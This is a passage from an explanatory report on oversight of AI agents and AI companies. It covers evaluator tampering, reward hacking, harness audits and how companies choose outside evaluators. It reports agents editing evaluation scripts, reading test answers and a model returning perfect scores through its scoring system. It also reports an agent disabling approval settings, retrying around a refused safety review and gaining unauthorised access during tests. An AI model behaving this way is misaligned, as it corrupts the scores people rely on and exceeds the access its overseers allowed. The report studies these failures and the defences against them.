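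MONA depends on an overseer who can judge a step before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead approved each summary based on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from it, the agent again learned to hide nationality, because doing so improved those decisions. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It reduces performance somewhat, because the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

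A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested MONA with approval from an imperfect learned model. Heath confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. The best agent with a learned overseer didn't block the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to block the camera yet, so this is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

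### People whose preferences the AI changes

Uninfluenceable learning treats what people want as a fact for the agent to discover. This stops working if the agent can change what people want, and so change the standards by which the same overseer judges.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob at first rates seeing the content at minus 100, but once it has changed him he rates it at plus 100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so it does best by changing him if there are three or more steps.

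Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, much like judging plans by the current reward function. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A system that serves original preferences can also have a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there.

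Short-sighted training doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow persuasion, but a system trained only to get the next click may favour misleading headlines. A system trained on longer-term results would have a reason to avoid them, because they lose the user's trust. MONA's overseer could account for that loss only by anticipating it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows an action plan only if no version of the person would prefer the system to do nothing. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. Mathematics alone can't determine which version of a person should count, because the same numbers can also describe a situation, such as education, in which the influence looks good. Someone has to make that choice on moral grounds before an uninfluenceable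 process has a fixed fact to learn.

### Removing the incentive or the access

These remedies change what an agent gains by influencing its overseer, but the agent can still do it. The alternative is to remove that ability, as Gujarat's lottery did. A plant still preferred a lenient auditor but could no longer choose one. Regulators can't redesign a plant owner's preferences, but AI designers can choose what they train an agent to pursue, so they can try both approaches.

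*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) measured the effect of letting agents reset an internal reward that helped them learn to solve a puzzle. Without this ability, the agents succeeded in all 20 training runs. When they could reset the reward with a free action, they succeeded in only 4 of 20. They appeared to do worse than agents trained without the internal reward, though that comparison used different random seeds.

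Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function will work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Removing the agent's incentive to tamper avoids this problem, as long as the method's assumptions hold. But an agent may still tamper by accident, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may cheat for reasons that didn't come from its reinforcement learning.

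A model can influence its feedback without seeking reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) concerns models trained on people's preferences between answers. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a brand, raters who choose them for their quality can reinforce the promotion too. This doesn't require the model to be aware that it is in training. Removing its incentive to raise its reward wouldn't prevent the problem, because the bias enters the reward function through honest ratings of the model's own answers.

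Designers can also check an agent's access more directly than its incentives. They can see whether it has permission to edit the file used to score it, but they can't yet reliably identify every reason a trained model might have to edit that file.

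## AI agents with write access to their own evaluator

AI agents often work in the same folder as the code that scores them. For example, an agent asked to improve a machine-learning model edits the training code, runs an evaluation script, reads the score and tries again. The easiest setup puts the training code, the script and the data in one workspace and lets the agent edit all of it. The agent can then raise its score by changing the script instead of improving the model. Formal models of tampering address this problem.

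Programming agents also have write access to their evaluator when the tests for their code are stored beside the code. Some systems use a second language model as a judge, but its instructions and settings are files too, which the agent may have permission to edit. A workspace can also hold the results of earlier evaluations, including the expected answers.

### Four sets of permissions

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) compared four sets of permissions for such a workspace. Agents built on two small language models worked on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and telling positive sentences from negative ones. Each attempt, or episode, began with a fresh copy of the workspace. Monitoring software recorded every edit, logged which data files the training code read, and compared the workspace's reported score with a reference score.

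The most permissive set of rules let the agent edit the evaluation script and let its training code read the test data. Another set locked the evaluator, so the harness (the software that runs the agent and scores its work) computed the score from a copy of the evaluation code outside the agent's workspace. The agent could still edit the copy in its workspace, but this did not affect the score. A third set stopped the training code from reading the test data but left the evaluator open to edits, and the strictest set combined both protections.

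Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried both kinds of cheating in every episode, to find out what each set of permissions would stop. They then ran ordinary agents and asked them only to improve the score. The results were the same for both language models.

| Permissions | Scripted attacks that altered the score through the evaluator | Scripted attacks that read test data | Ordinary agents' episodes with a compromised score |
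|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lock doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, because the harness always reports the score from the outside copy. The result would be the same even if every agent edited the script in every episode, as the scripted attacks did.

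Locking the evaluator made the median episode 25% to 31% longer for ordinary agents. A control agent that made no edits took only about 2% longer with both protections in place. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to ordinary agents running more rounds of evaluation, each of which the harness has to check. The lock would probably add a smaller percentage to a long training run, where evaluation takes up little of the time.

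### How often agents altered the evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen ran two types of ordinary agent for equal numbers of episodes and reported one combined rate: the agents tried to alter the evaluator in 50% of episodes with both language models. The result would be the same if one type tried every time and the other never did. In that case, the rate would depend on the mix of agents in the experiment, and adding a third type that left the evaluator alone would have lowered it to 33%.

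The definition of an attempt is also broad, covering any episode in which the agent proposed or made a change to the evaluation script. This includes clumsy changes by a model that was rewriting whatever files it could see. The edits were not all harmless, because compromised episodes reported scores well above the reference scores, but careless edits can inflate scores too.

The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies now deploy as agents. A more capable model could alter an evaluator more skilfully, but its developer may also have trained it harder not to. The experiment is good evidence that locking the evaluator protects the score, but weak evidence of how often today's agents would alter an unlocked one.

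### Answers left in the workspace

Agents could still read the test data after the evaluator was locked. Reading the answers isn't selection influence, because the evaluator and its settings stay the same, but it makes the score as worthless as changing the evaluator would. The logs recorded no attempts by the ordinary agents to read test data during training, but they could have missed reads by separate programs that the training code launched, and agents have cheated this way elsewhere.

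*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running AI agents that review contracts and code. In early tests, agents could read stored results from previous evaluations, and they passed all 47 cases in one set of contract reviews. After Wahi removed those files and the agents' tools, the same system passed 68.1%. Agents with access to the answers scored 100% on all six sets of tests, while those without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

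Part of the gap may come from losing the tools, because some agents got stuck in loops trying to use tools they no longer had. But one of the 47 contract cases was impossible to pass honestly, because its author had mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi discovered the problem because some agents passed this case, so they must have seen the expected answer.

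Wahi now plants one impossible case in each set of tests and treats a perfect score as a warning. This takes little effort and can catch a leak that nobody anticipated, but it works less well against an agent that avoids looking suspicious. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a possible example of such behavior. The model chose a less suspicious submission over a nearly perfect but obviously dishonest one, and it referred to avoiding detection in its reasoning.

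### Agents that rewrite their harness

An evaluator is easy to lock when the agent has no legitimate reason to change the harness. Self-improving agents have such a reason, because their task is to improve it. They propose a change, run the new version on some tasks, score it, keep it if it does well, and repeat. An agent that changes how the harness scores or selects versions can influence the evaluation of every later version.

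Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to audit the published records of five systems. They sorted the parts of a harness by five functional roles:

- Execution loads and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns its output into scores.
- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
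- Propagation passes versions, records and memory on to later rounds.

The auditing model looked for edits that broke one of seven obligations. For example, a stored result must match the real one, required tests must all be present, and the agent must stay within its permitted access. Such an edit counts as tampering even if it was unintentional or didn't raise the score, so an ordinary bug can qualify.

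| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits in the final best agent's history, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of agents | 84.6% | No reconstructable history |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the method for improving them | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | Coding agents | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces and shared settings | 29.6% | 1.0 |
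| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated researcher that doesn't rewrite its own harness. Wang and colleagues included it to see whether agents make similar edits when they can change only their workspaces and shared settings.

Many of the flagged edits have nothing to do with oversight. The auditing model classed 59% of HyperAgents' flagged edits as changes to evaluation, but the largest group in ADAS concerned execution. This breakdown is unreliable, because in tests with planted edits the model assigned the right role to only about 40% of the harmful ones, a figure that counts missed edits as errors.

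### The auditing model's own errors

Wang and colleagues tested the auditing model, GPT 5.6 Luna, by planting pairs of edits, one harmful and one harmless, in real harness changes. The two edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

A false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit can produce a much higher rate per iteration, because one iteration may contain many edits. If false alarms were independent, an iteration with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and an iteration with ten would have a 48% chance. AFlow's 18.3% could therefore consist largely of false alarms. ADAS's 84.6% would require about 29 harmless edits in every iteration to be explained the same way.

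The calculation may exaggerate the problem, since the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble harmful ones and ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the harmful edits, which would make the true rates higher. It might miss more in real records, because a model from the same family wrote the planted edits and Luna may have found their style easier to recognise. The evidence that some systems tamper with their harnesses much more often than others is fairly strong, but the individual percentages are rough.

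Stronger auditing models found more of the harmful edits but raised more false alarms. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones, at about 30 times Luna's cost. A small model that Wang and colleagues trained for the job found 83.4% of the harmful edits but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones, so its warnings barely helped to tell the two apart.

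In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Their survival shows that selection did not remove them, but not that they helped a version get selected. Testing whether they helped would require comparing the versions each system kept with those it discarded. An edit that Luna wrongly flagged would also survive.

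### Separating who proposes from who approves

Developers can prevent a self-improving agent from editing its evaluation and selection code while letting it rewrite the rest of its harness. This restriction suits a system that improves coding agents or workflows, but it conflicts more with the purpose of HyperAgents, which also tries to improve the improvement process.

Wahi instead divides the work among several language models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the agent's instructions, and a third grades the draft. Only a separate coordinating agent can apply the change or run the evaluation, and it must first run fixed checks on the draft. A draft that fails them can't go ahead, even if the grader gives it a high grade.

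An earlier failure shows why the grader's score isn't final. Wahi had asked one model to improve another model's instructions for rating code, and one change left the second model with no rating criteria. The harness filled in a middling score wherever it couldn't find a rating. These default scores happened to be closer to the human ratings than the second model's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system chose the broken version.

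In about 50 iterations, the checks and later tests rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, and three told the agent to read files or run commands. The count excludes any bad changes that went undetected. Wahi also designed the system and reported these results.

### A different judge for the final score

A system can also adapt to its judge without altering it. At one point Wahi's optimiser learned which wording the judge was more likely to pass. The pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. Blocking write access to the judge would not have prevented this, because nothing had changed the judge.

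*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the final score come from a different judge than the one that guided the improvement. The final judge could be a more capable model or use different criteria. The paper also suggests repeating the evaluation, combining several judges, and checking the judges against cases with verifiable answers or against human reviewers.

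When an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, the winner's score tends to be too high, just as the most favourable of ten audits of a plant would be. A second judge with unrelated errors would give the winner an accurate score on average. If the two judges' errors are normally distributed and equally large, with a correlation of 0.5, half of the overestimate remains in the second judge's score. Two judges built on the same model may therefore offer less protection than they seem to, because their errors may be correlated.

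Hidden test cases reveal whether an agent has memorised particular cases, but not whether it has learned to tailor its output to the judge, because the same judge may grade the hidden cases too. In Wahi's largest set of tests, changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that guided the work and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden cases. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but a language model judged both groups, so wording that it scored highly could have raised both pass rates.

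Developers can also lose the benefit of a separate judge through their own choices. If they try several final judges and publish the most favourable score, they are picking the overseer that favours them. If they keep revising the system until the final judge approves, that judge is guiding the improvement too.

### Frontier models and their test environments

Developers' reports contain some evidence on much larger models. *Reward Hacking* lists two cases in which Claude Mythos Preview changed its scoring system to return perfect scores during tests of dangerous capabilities. These cases show that a frontier model can do this, but not how often it happens.

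OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models would attack the harness, the infrastructure around their own evaluation. OpenAI selected extremely hard hacking exercises, in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, and placed a second such string in the harness. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the harness in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the real exercise in 1.3% of runs. Stealing the second string is closer to reading the answers than to altering the evaluator, but either would require the agent to exceed the access its task allowed.

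OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in this test doesn't establish that Astra would stay within every boundary elsewhere. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

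Incidents show that developers don't always know what an agent can reach during a test. Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

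OpenAI's models were also involved in an incident concerning Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult exercises like those in the harness test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Tests of a model's full abilities often leave out some of those safeguards, so the test environment needs strong limits of its own. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and begun monitoring all internal use of Astra models with tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

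An AI agent can also influence future overseers through the data that developers use to build them. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers, and its summary of the work lists falsified AI-monitoring labels as one of four kinds of misconduct. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to overlook what the labelling model had hidden, even if no agent could edit the monitor itself.

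### Approval settings in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox, which sets limits in advance on what they can do. For certain commands outside the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to check whether the command is safe and blocks it if not. The agent doesn't make this decision, but the protection depends on how the feature is configured.

OpenAI tested what models did just after Auto-review refused a request. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured review. GPT-6 Astra did neither. Retrying is a mild form of seeking a more favorable verdict, much as a failing industrial plant might try one auditor after another.

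OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. OpenAI flagged 34 runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, the user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. In another, Astra added an exception to a safeguard that controlled which code could go live. A language model simulated the tools' responses, so the real systems might have blocked what Astra tried to do.

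Clear instructions reduce such behaviour but don't eliminate it. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user. In adversarial workplace tests, this policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it.

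A permission that the agent can't change would give firmer protection, but only if it covers every route to the setting. A rule that stopped Astra from editing its own approval settings would not have stopped it from turning off the approval settings of the hourly helper, which is a separate agent. The rule would also have to cover any agent that Astra creates or configures. Users would then have to approve more changes themselves, many of them harmless, and could start approving them without reading them.

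## AI companies that choose their outside evaluators

Locking the code that scores an AI agent stops the agent from changing its own results, but the company that built the agent still runs the tests and decides what to publish. Outside evaluators check the company, though the company usually decides which evaluators get access. They measure what its models can do, look for signs that a model deceives people or evades controls, try to defeat the company's monitoring systems, and review its risk reports.

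OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes among its testers. OpenAI had no say over who worked at the government institutes, but the institutes could test its unreleased models only because OpenAI agreed to share them.

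### What evaluators need from the company

An evaluator needs a model to test, information about how the company trained and used it, computing power, and permission to publish. Donors can pay the evaluator's staff, but only the company can provide access to an unreleased model.

Evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before releasing them, and the risk then depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

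The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Running the tests on the company's own computers risks exposing the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both developers and evaluators need privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods of providing it.

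An AI company that controls evaluators' access has much the same power over them as a company has over an auditor it chooses and pays. Even an evaluator that takes no payment may soften a report in the hope of getting access again.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check the company's safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require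 narrow redactions.

Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, and a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the promise lets each company choose its own.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended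 on the redacted material.

Redactions like these make the choice of evaluator more important, because readers who can't check a conclusion against the evidence have to trust METR's judgement, and therefore Anthropic's choice of METR. Accountants can check a company's books against published rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. For that reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on opaque judgement in this field.

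Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. One is the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. It said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

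Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the staff who run the evaluations may care a great deal about keeping it. Its programmers' reliance on Claude Code gives the firm another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

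### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They don't get employee-like access. Each has an agreed subject:

- Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
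- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An evaluator in this position may work honestly and thoroughly on the questions it was given and still miss a problem outside them.

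Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but using them to keep out a harsh critic would be a form of selection influence.

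The agreements also limit what evaluators can publish, though the evaluators secured some right to describe those limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

| Evaluator | Length | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depend on them |
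| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Refused requests for access, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

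The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like a company's audit committee, it belongs to the organisation under review but is separate from its managers. Transluce can bypass those managers by taking concerns, including complaints about access, directly to the committee, but the public won't see the unredacted findings.

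In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

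Even approved employees may hesitate to speak. In October, three former OpenAI employees told NPR that the company had dismissed them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. Staff who believe the accusation have a reason to tell an evaluator less, whether or not it is true.

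### How the arrangements can end

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei promised that evaluators' access would be ongoing, but a promise is weaker than a fixed term that the company can't shorten. Breaking the promise would have some consequences for Anthropic, because METR is well known and could say publicly that it had lost its access, and the October announcement would make its departure hard to hide.

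OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end on their own, so OpenAI doesn't need to dismiss either evaluator. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the second assessment. If the second assessment never happens, outsiders will notice, but they may not be able to tell whether OpenAI disliked the first report or the two sides disagreed about terms.

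A company with several evaluators can also renew some and drop others. If OpenAI renewed only its more lenient evaluators, the group would become more lenient even if each member kept the same standards. OpenAI's four evaluators study different subjects, so it can't opinion shop by collecting four verdicts on the same question and publishing the most favorable. For the same reason, readers have no second verdict on a question to compare with the first.

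### Evaluators on their own independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that if METR followed accountants' rules on independence, it would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Those rules would generally disqualify an accountant who lives with or is dating someone at the client.

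METR depends less on companies for money. It has said in past reports that AI companies did not pay it for its evaluations, though they gave it free access and computing credit. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to fund risk assessments. With that much money it can afford to lose a client, but donations can't replace access to Anthropic's internal models.

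After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from the public report, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered OpenAI's review reasonable because METR hadn't intended the report as robust formal oversight.

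The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

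METR criticised Anthropic again in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It has also published reports of new weaknesses it found in the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

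This record makes it unlikely that Anthropic punishes every unwelcome finding, but it doesn't show how the company would respond to a much more costly one. A company benefits from learning about a flaw in its monitoring, and it can withstand criticism of its reasoning when the critic agrees that the risk is low. A report that a model was too dangerous to use could cost it billions of dollars, and neither METR nor Anthropic has yet faced that situation in public.

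### The companies' reasons for choosing

Companies have good reasons to be careful about which evaluators they admit. Anthropic says that some of the information its evaluators see would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Attackers can also target the evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

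Expertise is also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Many people with this experience have worked at AI companies or know people who work there. Strict rules against social ties could therefore exclude many of those best able to find a problem.

The companies admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, and an evaluator chosen by the company is better than no outside evaluation. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise, but still calls its four assessors good choices and welcomes the programme.

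These reasons justify screening evaluators more than they justify choosing them. A company could reject candidates who pose a security risk while an outside body chooses among the rest. Scarcity is a harder problem, because choosing among three or four qualified groups changes little if they all share the same friends and assumptions. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that AI companies for now decide alone what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company that controls this information has a commercial interest in the result, even if its security concerns are genuine.

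### Laws and bills

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its second draft included external evaluation as Measure 16. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

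The code still lets the developer choose the evaluator. The public call makes the choice more visible, since a qualified group that applied and was turned down could say so. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to models after release, and should not retaliate against them for their tests or published findings if the evaluators meet certain conditions. The rule against retaliation protects an evaluator from a lawsuit or a blocked account, but it doesn't entitle the evaluator to another contract.

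The AI Act itself lets the Commission evaluate a model directly or choose independent experts to do it, and fine a developer that refuses access. But the Commission can do these evaluations only to check compliance when it lacks enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, so they don't replace routine testing by evaluators the developer chose.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. Readers can compare reports to see whether an evaluator's role has shrunk, but the law doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator or to explain why one has left.

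*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer couldn't choose who gave that approval, but it might still choose who produced the evidence if the regulator relied on tests by firms that developers hire, much as securities regulators rely on audited accounts. Who picks the evaluator would also matter under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards and so would leave more to the evaluator's judgement.

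The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This comes closest to the bank examiners Anthropic used as a comparison, because the government would choose its own staff and a company couldn't dismiss them. A company could still try to influence the choice by lobbying the officials in charge or hiring away an evaluator it found difficult. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, AI companies would probably keep choosing their own evaluators until about the middle of 2028.

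## Which rules keep the choice of overseer out of reach

If lawmakers stopped AI companies from choosing their own evaluators, they would have to decide who chooses instead. Regulators, editors and engineers have tried several answers to the same problem in other fields. The table groups these cases by how the overseen agent could influence its overseer: by nominating it, paying it, changing its settings or removing it.

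| Channel | Case | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | Factories choosing pollution auditors | Field experiment that also changed pay and checking | Strong for the whole arrangement, weak for nomination alone |
| Nominate | Companies choosing auditors | Estimates of the opinion each company avoided | Moderate |
| Nominate | Authors suggesting reviewers | Comparisons of reviewers on the same manuscript | Strong that verdicts are kinder, weak on why |
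| Nominate | Conference reviewers bidding on friends' papers | Reported cases, and simulations on conference data | Strong that it can work, weak on how often it happens |
| Nominate | Plaintiffs choosing judges | Court rules and assignment records | Strong that plaintiffs get the judge they pick |
| Nominate | AI companies choosing evaluators | Published terms of access | Strong that companies choose, weak on harm |
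| Pay | Factories and companies renewing their auditors | The same field experiment, a formal model and interviews | Moderate |
| Configure | AI agents editing their evaluators | Controlled experiment, audits of published records, incidents | Strong that locks work, weak on how often current models need them |
| Remove | OpenAI's directors | One well-documented event | Strong that it happened, weak as a guide to other boards |
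| Remove | Inspectors general | Documented dismissals | Strong that it happened, weak on how much oversight it cost |

The evidence is strongest where someone measured actual conditions separately, as engineers did at chimneys and drains in Gujarat. It is weakest on the removal of overseers, because powerful overseers are rarely removed and their removals tend to coincide with other changes, such as staff cuts.

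### One test for every rule

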